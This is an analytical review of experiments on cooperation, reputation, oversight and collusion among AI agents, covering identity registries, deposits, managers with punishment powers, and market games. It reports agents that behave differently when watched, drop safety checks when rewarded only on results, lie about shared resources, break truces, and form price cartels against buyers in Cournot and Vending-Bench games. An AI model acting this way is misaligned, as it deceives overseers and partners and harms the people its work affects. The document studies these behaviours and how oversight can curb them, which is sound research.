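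In *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei tested what happens when people can avoid having a record. The 236 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of four, with a random partner from the group each round and a 95% chance of another round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points, and mutual defection earned each 10. A lone defector got 30 and their partner got 5.

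In some versions, participants chose before each round whether to show their identification number. If they hid it, the round left no record. Hiding was either free or cost 2 points. Kamei also varied whether participants saw only their own past dealings with a partner or the recorded choices of everyone in the group. The table shows how often they cooperated:

| Records available | Numbers always shown | Hiding free | Hiding costs 2 points |
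|---|---|---|---|
| Own dealings with the partner | 61.6% | 29.7% | 67.0% |
| Everyone's recorded choices | 76.0% | 57.4% | 72.9% |

With no identification numbers, the rate was 33.4%. The option to hide for free therefore eliminated the benefit of identity when participants saw only their own dealings, but much of the benefit remained when records were shared. Kamei writes in the abstract that participants failed to cooperate when hiding was free, which fits only the case without shared records.

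Participants hid 30–40% of the time when it was free and about 3% of the time when it cost 2 points. When hiding was free, those who hid cooperated in fewer than one round in ten.

The fee alone was too small to remove the temptation to hide and defect. A participant who did so against a cooperative partner still got 28 points after paying it, compared with 25 for cooperating. But partners cooperated less with people who hid, and Kamei suggests that a price of zero is especially tempting. An AI agent, or an operator comparing profits, may not react to a zero price that way, so agents might need a larger fee. Hiding in the experiment was also milder than renaming, because participants who hid for a round kept their old number and its record.

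### What each substitute needs

Most proposals for agents try to make identities harder to discard or to make them matter less:

| Substitute | What it needs | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | A link from the name to the agent's software or principal | Public registries in use since January, but without independent checks as of mid-May |
| Forfeitable deposits | Money at risk and a trusted judge of misconduct | Proposed, and studied in economic models |
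| Operator's reputation | An identifiable operator that controls the agent | Already applies to firms that sell agents; a new legal form for agents is only proposed |
| Limits set in advance | A way to check agents and stop them | Proofs that an agent's software is unchanged are still at the research stage |

### Registered identities

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on public blockchains, and people are already using it. It has one registry for identities, another for ratings and a third for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the records from three blockchains, from the launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May:

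| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The rules stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another account.

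Fake ratings are also effective. Suppose an agent has ten honest ratings averaging 80 out of 100, and customers trust agents that score 90. Ten fake ratings of 100, which would cost less than 3 cents in total on Base, raise the average to 90. In practice it often takes fewer, because most agents have few ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that a single top rating was enough for the median agent.

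They flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. This probably flags some honest reviewers, since unrelated people can share a funding source. Most agents also had little worth protecting. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, so the data do not show how the registry would perform in a market with more money at stake.

Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the registry for independent checks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) had found the registry too sparsely used to study.

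Even honest ratings would not reliably show how an agent will behave, because ERC-8004 ties an identity to an account and not to the software behind it, so the owner can change the software or sell the identity. Hu and colleagues raise a similar objection to Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which relies on self-written descriptions of agents and, by design, hides how they work.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each principal's influence on ratings, however many accounts it has. That requires knowing who the principal is. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identity, which ties every action to a person and is the only kind a court needs to order compensation. A partner that wants to know whether it is dealing with the same agent as last week needs "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another.

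### Deposits

A deposit can deter misconduct even if the agent disappears afterwards. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or steal some of the money it handles and start again. A good reputation brings in more business, which makes honesty more valuable but also gives the agent more to steal.

Suppose an agent earns 5% of the money it handles each month, could steal 80% of it, and would have to spend $50 to set up a new identity:

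| Money handled per month | Honest fee for the month | Gain from stealing, after setting up again |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2.50 | −$10 |
| $100 | $5 | $30 |
| $1,000 | $50 | $750 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $7,950 |

A fixed cost for new identities deters the smallest agent but does little to deter the largest. At $1,000 a month, stealing brings in $700 more than the month's fee. Losing its reputation would have to cost the agent at least 14 more months of fees to deter this, which is unlikely if it can rebuild its record in a few weeks.

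If the agent must also put down a $715 deposit, which it forfeits if it steals, the gain from stealing falls to $35. If tying up the money costs 2% a month, the honest agent keeps about $36 of its $50 fee, so honesty is slightly better even for an agent that ignores the future. But the honest agent loses more than a quarter of its income. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits can also affect how much effort an honest agent makes, and an agent without savings may be unable to enter the market.

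Deposits do not require an agent to feel or remember anything. They can work even when nobody knows the principal, because someone else already holds the money. But someone has to decide whether the agent cheated. This was easy in CoopEval's contracts because the game software tracked every move. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, assigns this job to an evaluator, who either releases a client's payment or refunds it. The agent loses its fee for bad work but does not forfeit a deposit.

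### The operator's or model maker's name

Reputation could instead belong to whoever runs the agents, but sharing a reputation can undermine cooperation. Bedewi, Whitaker and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *The implications of shared identity on indirect reciprocity*, with 100 simple agents playing a donation game. Cooperation fell rapidly once about 15 of them shared one reputation. An agent that helped bore the whole loss but shared the credit, so free-riders could benefit from the others' good reputation.

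This result depends on each agent keeping its own earnings. If one company runs a thousand copies and collects all their profits, it bears both the cost of helping and the damage from refusing, so a shared reputation gives it an incentive to cooperate. The simulation also set the cost of helping at 70% of the benefit, which makes cooperation hard to sustain.

The free-rider problem is more serious for model makers. Hu and colleagues cite an index of AI agents in which most products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An operator that instructs one of these models to cheat keeps the profit, while the maker and its other customers share the damage to the model's name. Partners can therefore learn something about a model's general behaviour from its maker's reputation, but that reputation gives a single operator little reason to be honest, and less than the operator's own reputation does.

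For agents that act with little human control, Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, so a victim could sue it. They expect the agents running an A-corp to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste its resources. No one has tested this prediction, and creating A-corps would require new law.

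### Limits set in advance

Hu and colleagues would rather restrict what agents can do than rate them afterwards. An agent that can spend at most $50 without approval can lose or steal at most $50 through unapproved spending, whatever its name or history. Replacing the agent with a copy gets around the limit if each new copy gets another $50, but not if the limit applies to the operator's account.

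One proposal would tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new check and resets its reputation. Software would also compare the agent's actions with its declared purpose and restrict or stop the agent when they don't match.

These measures do not depend on the agent caring about its reputation, but they require someone with access to its software and the authority to intervene. Hu and colleagues present them as a direction for research and leave open how large a change should count. If every new memory counted, an agent that takes notes would be treated as a new agent after each task. If memories did not count, an attacker could change the agent's behaviour by planting false ones without triggering a check.

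## How oversight changes what agents do

Limits on an agent's actions need an overseer to check and enforce them. The overseer can be a person, an institution or another agent. Agents may act differently just because someone is watching, or because they could be penalised. Either effect may depend on whether the overseer is accountable for how it uses its position. Experiments often change several of these factors at once, so an effect that researchers attribute to punishment may have another cause.

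### Watching eyes

The best-known evidence that people respond to observation alone comes from a university coffee room. For *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) put a new picture above an honesty box each week for ten weeks, alternating between eyes and flowers. The 48 members of the department paid 2.76 times as much per litre of milk in the weeks with eyes, although nobody was likely to see them if they didn't pay. *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* (Bateson, Callow and colleagues, 2013) lists later studies in which eye images increased charitable giving and reduced littering and bicycle theft.

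Reviews that pool many experiments disagree about whether images of watching eyes change people's behaviour. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that such images make people more generous. Its two analyses covered 26 and 27 experiments, the larger with nearly 20,000 participants, according to *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016). *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) found that the images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35% across 15 experiments. The broadest review, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), combined 216 results and found a real but small effect of about 0.12 standard deviations.

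Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replies that most of the failed replications took place in laboratories, where participants know they are in an experiment. They already feel watched and are often generous to begin with, so pictures of eyes can add little. This is a reasonable defence of the coffee-room result, but Wang and colleagues found that the type of experiment made no significant difference to the effect.

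Real observers have modest effects too. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 results and found a correlation of 0.141 between being observable and behaving prosocially, which explains about 2% of the variation in prosocial behavior. The effect was larger in social dilemmas than in bargaining games, and larger when people expected their choices to affect how others would treat them.

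Two later experiments found that being observed had no effect. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, asked 355 students to divide $10 with a stranger. Students who knew that everyone in the session would see their decision felt more observed but gave no more than the others. In *Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020), participants could waste less electricity by accepting a longer laboratory session, but they were no more willing to do so when observers were present.

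### Telling agents that they are watched

A 2026 experiment tried something similar with language models, but it measured only how they wrote. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026), four agents running on GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI can be conscious. The researchers ran 100 debates, 20 for each of five notices about who was watching. They measured how much the agents' variety of vocabulary (different words as a share of all words) rose between the first and last rounds, and how long the messages were:

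| What the notice told the agents | Rise in vocabulary variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no observer named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI auditing system is monitoring you, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

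Only the top and bottom rows differed significantly in vocabulary, so the experiment did not establish a difference between monitored and unmonitored agents. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also conclude that human observers affect models more than an AI auditor does, but the AI-auditor debates did not differ significantly from any of the others. The averages in their replication match the first set to within half a percentage point, which is puzzling because samples of 20 debates with this much variation would normally differ by much more.

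These results don't show whether observation makes agents cooperate, because the debaters had no budget to share and nothing to gain by free-riding. The closest evidence is the test by Jung and colleagues described earlier, in which small models cooperated 4 to 12 percentage points more when told that future opponents would see their choice.

Nettle's point about laboratories also applies to AI models that can recognise a test. Suppose an agent contributes 20 tokens when it believes it is being watched and 5 when it does not. Researchers tell half of the agents that nobody is watching, but 80% of those agents assume the game is a test and contribute 20 anyway. The "unwatched" agents then contribute 17 tokens on average, so the experiment shows an effect of 3 tokens when the true effect is 15. An experiment that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that agents would behave the same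 way when nobody is watching.

### A manager with the power to punish

Penalties are easier to study because they change the payoffs. Seyedin and colleagues added a manager to the public goods game described at the start, in which five agents have 20 tokens each and the pool is multiplied by 1.6. They call this version the Hierarchical Game.

The manager is one of the five players. It sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. After each round it can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowers or raises a worker's earnings by three. In most versions, agents can send one public and one private message before they contribute. Every prompt includes an instruction to maximise the agent's own total earnings.

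As before, a worker that keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6. To deter free-riding, a punishment has to take more than that:

| Tokens the manager spends on a free-rider | Free-rider loses | Gain from free-riding after punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 15 | −1.4 |

Five tokens are enough to deter one full free-rider, so a budget of 10 can deter two. If all four workers free-ride and the manager divides its budget evenly, each loses 7.5 and is still 6.1 ahead. The same budget can therefore sustain cooperation in a group that already cooperates but fail to restore it in one where everybody free-rides. The manager could solve this by announcing the order in which it will punish free-riders. The first worker on the list would then do better to contribute, which would put the next worker first, and so on down the list.

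The manager also needs an incentive to punish. If a punished worker contributes all 20 tokens in the next round, the manager receives 6.4 more tokens from the pool, so it recovers the 5 tokens it spent on punishing in a single round. As with punishment by ordinary members, a selfish manager's threat is not credible in the last round. But in earlier rounds the manager has no reason to wait for someone else to punish, because nobody else can, and this eases the second-order free-rider problem.

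This kind of oversight, like other punishment within a round, does not require reputations. An agent without memory can still respond to it if the agent's prompt describes the manager's powers.

### Was it the manager or the talking?

Seyedin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in June 2026, when stronger models were already available. Most games lasted 20 rounds, and most conditions had five trials. In groups of copies of one model, Grok's cooperation rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. Qwen's rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group got its manager.

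These percentages count any contribution above zero as cooperation, even one token out of 20. Claude scored 100% without a manager but gave only 10 tokens on average.

A bigger problem is that the groups with a manager could send messages and the groups without one could not. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the messages and left out the manager. This table shows the cooperation rate, with the average contribution in brackets:

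| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (16.6) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% (9.7) | 98% (13.5) | 100% (15.1) | 100% (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% (5.6) | 31.5% (3.3) | 99.5% (15.0) | 93% (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% (0.4) | 77.5% (12.2) | 95% (19.0) | 95% (19.0) |
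| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 15.5% (1.2) | 55.5% (5.3) | 62% (5.7) |

Messages alone brought Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%. Adding a manager can account for only about 5 points of Grok's increase, and its effect on Qwen ranges from a 6-point drop to a 14-point gain. Most of the improvement seems to come from letting the agents talk, although the researchers write that enforcement rescues defectors.

Public messages worked much better than private ones. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages encourage side deals, while public ones create norms. A simpler possible reason is that four other agents learn the sender's plans from a public message, but only one does from a private message.

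Having a manager did not make Qwen more honest. The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter. Qwen broke 13–33% of its promises with a manager. Without one, it broke 20% when it could use both kinds of message and 34% when it could use only public ones.

The results also vary a lot between experiments. The researchers ran the version with no manager and no messages in two experiments. Between the two, Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 96% to 55.5%, while DeepSeek's rose from 64% to 97%. With an elected manager, Qwen cooperated at most 76% of the time in one experiment but at least 88.5% in another, where the only planned change was a sentence about whether the other players were people or AI. A difference of 14 points for Qwen could easily be chance.

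### Mixed groups

The mixed groups give better evidence that a manager helps, because their agents could send messages whether or not they had one. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, all six groups cooperated 99–100% of the time. Without a manager, the group that left out Qwen stayed at 99.5%, but the five groups that included it fell to between 80.5% and 90%.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can get one free-rider to cooperate but not two. They point to a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, which cooperated 99.5% of the time without a manager. But their results include a counterexample, the group without Grok, which cooperated only 85.5% of the time even though Qwen was its only habitual free-rider. A group of five would cooperate 80% of the time if one member never contributed and the others always did, so peers hardly changed Qwen's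 behavior there. Qwen may cooperate more with four Claude agents than with a mixture of models. Each of these groups had only two trials.

Cooperation also depended on which model was the manager. When Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managed four Qwen workers, cooperation was 91–95%, well above the level in the main manager experiment, where Qwen managed Qwen. Contributions averaged 18–19 tokens under Claude and Grok and 13 under GPT-4o. The results list no punishments or rewards in any of these games. This is consistent with deterrence, since an effective threat does not have to be carried out, but the Qwen workers may also have been following the manager's messages.

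### Holding the manager to account

A manager can also misuse its position. The researchers varied how much of its decisions the other agents could see, whether the job paid, and whether the group could vote the manager out.

In the open version, everyone saw each punishment and the manager's reason for it. In the anonymous version, the punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens. Claude's rate of broken promises rose from 0% in the open version to 2.0% in the anonymous one, GPT-4o's from 0% to 2.4% and Grok's from 0% to 4.3%. DeepSeek stayed at 0% and Qwen at about 21%. Each model sent at most 500 public messages across the five trials, so Claude's increase comes from at most ten broken promises.

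Seyedin and colleagues compare this to the watching-eyes effect, but the workers were equally observed in both versions because the manager saw every contribution. The versions differed in how much workers could learn from each other's punishments. The researchers measured the workers' honesty here, but not whether managers punished more fairly when others could see.

A salary of 5 tokens per round made the agents more interested in the job. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, at 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round). With the salary, Claude's rate rose to 24 and Qwen's to 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok started making offers at rates between 1 and 7, while GPT-4o still made none. The researchers describe the offers as trading votes for rewards, but some of their printed examples look like ordinary coordination, such as Qwen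 offering to contribute 10 tokens if its partner does the same. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

Elections almost never removed a manager. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model re-elected their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48. The voting rule helps the incumbent, because each of the five agents has one vote and can vote for itself. If all five do, they tie, and an incumbent that gets one more vote wins. But most of these groups were already cooperating, so the voters may have had little reason to replace their manager. A better test would give the group a bad manager and see whether the agents voted it out.

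### When the overseer sees only the result

The manager in the Hierarchical Game knows exactly what each worker contributed, but overseers often see only what the whole team produced. The economist Bengt Holmström modelled this problem, known as moral hazard in teams, in 1982. Suppose an agent gives up *c* to make an effort that raises the team's output by *d*, and the agent receives a share α of the output. The effort is worthwhile for the team if *d* > *c*, but for the agent only if α × *d* > *c*.

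Suppose five agents share their output equally, and each can run a check that takes effort worth 3 units and adds 10 units to the output. An agent that runs the check gets back only 2 units, so nobody does it, and the team loses a net 7 units for every check skipped. Each agent would need at least 30% of the output to make checking worthwhile, which adds up to 150% for all five, so no division of the output can motivate them all.

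An outsider could solve this by paying each agent 10 if the checks add the full 50, and nothing otherwise. An agent that skipped its check would then save 3 but lose 10. But the outsider has to keep the money when the team falls short, and one honest mistake would leave every agent unpaid. An agent that expects another to skip its check also has no reason to run its own.

Malenfant (2026) turned this into a game for language models in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent chooses among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, and to do so the partner has to pay a fee and give up paid work of its own. The partner can then post an anonymous warning.

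In one version, the software controlled the partner and guaranteed that checking would lead to success. Success was worth 1 point to the pair, and Malenfant varied the share that went to the agent being tested. Checking cost the agent 0.35 points in lost work plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, the total cost was 0.45 points, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff should check only if its share is above 45%. With a 30% share, it would not check, although checking would leave the pair 0.55 points better off.

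Three models followed this rule closely. The table shows how often they checked when their share was 5 percentage points below the break-even point, exactly at it, and 5 points above it:

| Model | Below | At break-even | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |

Fable 5, by contrast, checked 98% of the time in the simple version even when checking left it worse off, although it showed when asked that it understood the payoffs perfectly. Its written reasons sometimes mentioned protecting the partner. But in the full game, where the partner was another agent, it checked only 56% of the time when there was no fee and 6% of the time when the fee was 0.15. Its teams never succeeded at any fee. Its willingness to help in the simple version is weak evidence of how it would behave in a longer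 task.

Malenfant also shows that agents can largely stop doing safety checks when an overseer rewards results alone. An automated tool rewrote the agents' prompts to raise their scores. Team success for the model Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51% to 0.3%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have thought that the team was doing its safety checks perfectly. The agents could avoid the unsafe option without checking because, in the original game, it was always the one that looked most valuable. Removing this pattern reduced success to 12.5%, and reversing it reduced success to zero.

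A second training method rewarded checks for the difference they made to the outcome. With this method, Muse and Opus kept checking and succeeded under all three patterns. This kind of oversight requires access to the agents' steps as well as their results.

### Leaders who take more for themselves

The manager in the Hierarchical Game can destroy workers' tokens but cannot keep them. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studied leaders that can take from a shared resource and see what the others take, but cannot punish them.

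Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Ordinary members can take up to $30 each per round. Whatever is left doubles, up to the original $120, but the pool is lost for good if less than $12 remains. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool before doubling. If all four agents take $15 each, the pool refills and each agent earns 20 points.

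Borah compared a group of equals with three kinds of leader. A boss moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. A king also moves last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per figure:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
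|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 90% | 47% | 23% | 13% |

Five more models showed the same overall pattern. A boss had no larger allowance than anyone else, and this limit clearly helped GPT-5, which sustained the pool under a boss but never under a king. Even so, having a boss roughly halved the average survival rate. Kings that could lie misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, and most of the models understated it.

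The greediest kings did badly for themselves. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each and leave $75. A king that takes all of it earns 25 points and then nothing, while one that takes $15 earns 20 points a round, or 240 over the whole game. GPT-4o mini's kings took about $73 in the first round, which destroyed the pool. Yet when Borah asked the models separately whether taking the maximum or a sustainable amount would earn more, all six in the table answered correctly at least 92% of the time.

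When Borah replaced the titles with neutral names, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave almost the same results, so the word "king" does not seem to be the cause.

The game comes from an experiment on people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in their first round, which Borah treats as close to human behaviour. But GPT-4o had a reason to hold back that the people lacked, because it had 11 more rounds to play and taking too much could hurt it in those rounds. The people played only once, so every dollar they left in the pool cost them money.

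### A norm or only compliance?

Agents that contribute because a manager can punish them are complying with a threat rather than following a norm. A norm depends on what members expect of each other, so it should continue without the manager as long as those expectations hold.

The experiments so far cannot separate the two. Seyedin and colleagues compared groups that had a manager throughout with groups that never had one, so they could not see what happens after a manager leaves. When Qwen and Grok played together in mixed groups without a manager, both models' contributions fell towards zero by round 20, which suggests that neither has a stable norm of its own. But in the group with four Claude agents, Qwen kept contributing for all 20 rounds with no threat of punishment, which fits a norm that depends on what others do.

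A more direct test would let a group play ten rounds under a manager and then change the manager's powers, telling the agents about the change:

| From round 11 | Manager sees each contribution | Manager can punish |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Yes |
| Observer only | Yes | No |
| Sees only the total | No | Yes |
| No manager | No | No |

If contributions collapse as soon as the manager loses the power to punish, the agents were responding to the threat. If contributions hold up while the manager can only watch but fall when it leaves, being watched matters by itself. If they hold up with no manager, the agents may have a norm, or they may contribute regardless of the circumstances, like the models described earlier that contributed an equal share even when there was no risk to avoid.

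Replacing one contributor with a scripted free-rider would help to distinguish agents that follow a norm from agents with a fixed habit. Agents that follow a norm should object, contribute less or try to get the free-rider to contribute, while those with a fixed habit should carry on as before. The researchers would also have to let the agents talk in every version of the experiment, since messages had a large effect in the Hierarchical Game.

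The difference between a threat and a norm matters when operators reset agents. An operator can restore a threat by adding a sentence to the prompt, as long as someone can still carry it out. A norm depends on what agents have learned to expect from each other, and a memory wipe removes those expectations unless the new prompt or the other agents supply them again.

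## When agents cooperate against the people they work for

Firms that collude to keep prices high are cooperating in the sense used so far, so anything that helps them cooperate hurts their buyers.

### Two firms and their buyers

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each unit costs $40 to make. Each firm chooses how many units to make, and the price in dollars is 100 minus half the total. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

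If the firms make *x* and *y* units, the first one's profit is *x* × (60 − (*x* + *y*) ÷ 2). This is largest when *x* = 60 − *y* ÷ 2, and the same rule holds for the other firm with the letters swapped. Both conditions are met when each firm makes 40 units, which is the equilibrium. Together, though, the firms would earn most by making 60 units, or 30 each:

| | B makes 30 | B makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
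| **A makes 30** | $900, $900 | $750, $1,000 |
| **A makes 40** | $1,000, $750 | $800, $800 |

With these two options, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If they cooperate, the price rises from $60 to $70 and the firms gain a total of $200. The buyers' benefit, meaning the most they would have paid for their units minus what they did pay, falls by $700, from $1,600 to $900.

Repeated meetings and shared records could help these firms as much as they help players in a public goods game. Enforceable contracts, which produced the most cooperation in CoopEval, could do the same.

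Firms with two products can also collude by dividing the market, so that each firm leaves one product to its rival. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 gradually began doing this, though they were not told to collude and exchanged no messages.

### A written ban and an enforced rule

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the same kind of market to test two remedies. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products, with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. They saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes for themselves. Three of the six pairings matched a model with itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three mixed these models. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three regimes:

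- No governance: the agents received only the business instructions.
- A written ban: the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It also warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but nobody enforced it.
- Published rules with penalties: software checked every round for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round (at least $200), and could finally suspend the firm. Firms that returned to normal production could work off their penalties.

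The researchers measured how much each firm specialised in one product and how much a single firm dominated each product. They compared both figures with the market's equilibrium and graded every run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
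| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The ban had a small effect on average but larger effects on some models. Grok's average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the ban, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

### Why the penalties worked better

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with one condition. A penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it is at least as large as the gain from colluding.

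Suppose firm 1 makes product A for $40 and product B for $50, firm 2 has the opposite costs, and each product's price follows the formula above. In equilibrium each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price, it earns $1,800, a gain of $356. The chance of a fine must then be at least this high:

| Share of profit taken | Fine | Chance needed to deter |
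|---|---|---|
| 35% | $630 | 56% |
| 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | $1,800 | 20% |

A ban without a penalty cannot meet the condition, however closely someone watches the agents. An agent might still obey such a ban, but this one competed with an instruction to maximise profit, and even its wording included an instruction for each firm to maximise its profit independently.

However, the threat of penalties was not enough by itself. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. Agents therefore often changed course only after a penalty, unlike the Qwen workers described earlier, who cooperated under managers that never punished them.

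The enforced regime also gave the agents more information. Every round, each firm received a notice with its status and advice to "diversify across commodities". An agent that followed this advice would have improved its grade even if it did not care about the fines. Separating the two effects would require a version with the same notices and no penalties.

Like a manager's threat, these penalties can influence an agent that has no memory. They also still apply to the firm if its operator resets the agent or replaces the model.

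### Market division without high prices

The grades measure how firms divide production, not how much buyers pay. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this in the example above, each favoring a different product, 85 units of each product reach the market and the price is $57.50, compared with $63.33 in equilibrium. The run would count as severe collusion even though buyers pay less than they would under ordinary competition.

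Firms can also keep prices high while receiving a grade of 0. If each firm makes 30 units of each product, the price is $70, the same as under a monopoly, and each firm earns $1,500, more than in equilibrium. The grade is 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates. The enforcement software might detect this, since it also checks for firms whose output stays too similar. No run in the experiment had a grade of 0, so the agents did not evade the measure this way.

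The fines may account for part of the fall in profits, so it is unclear whether buyers gained. The experiment is good evidence that automatic penalties reduce the behaviour they target, but weaker evidence that they protect buyers, especially since the software penalised the same patterns the researchers used to measure success.

### Cartels among vending machines

Agents that can write to each other can agree on prices openly. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, groups of three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. The prompts explained how to send messages but let agents stay silent. All the models tested formed cartels.

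Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has studied such agreements over longer periods. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. In a 2026 contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

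Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the results, describes how one of these agreements failed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when they cost $1.50 to buy. Once its rivals had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and the next day it charged $2.14 as well. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it. The management never acted on any of the agents' complaints.

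A rough calculation shows why the agreement was so fragile. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest, and split their purchases equally when prices match:

| Prices | Cheating seller's daily profit | Each other seller's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| One charges $2.14 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |

The agent that cheats gains $12.70 on the first day. If the others only match its price, it loses 10 cents a day from then on, so it takes 127 days to lose what it gained. Rivals would have to threaten a much larger price cut to deter cheating. After the cheating, buyers save only a cent a bottle until someone cuts prices further, so a broken cartel does not guarantee competitive prices.

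Agents in this contest had little reason to trust each other. They knew their rivals were AI systems, but not which models were behind the rivals' human names. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also reports. No one enforced agreements, so Opus 5 tried to do it itself, offering rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to the retail prices it wanted and threatening a price war if they refused.

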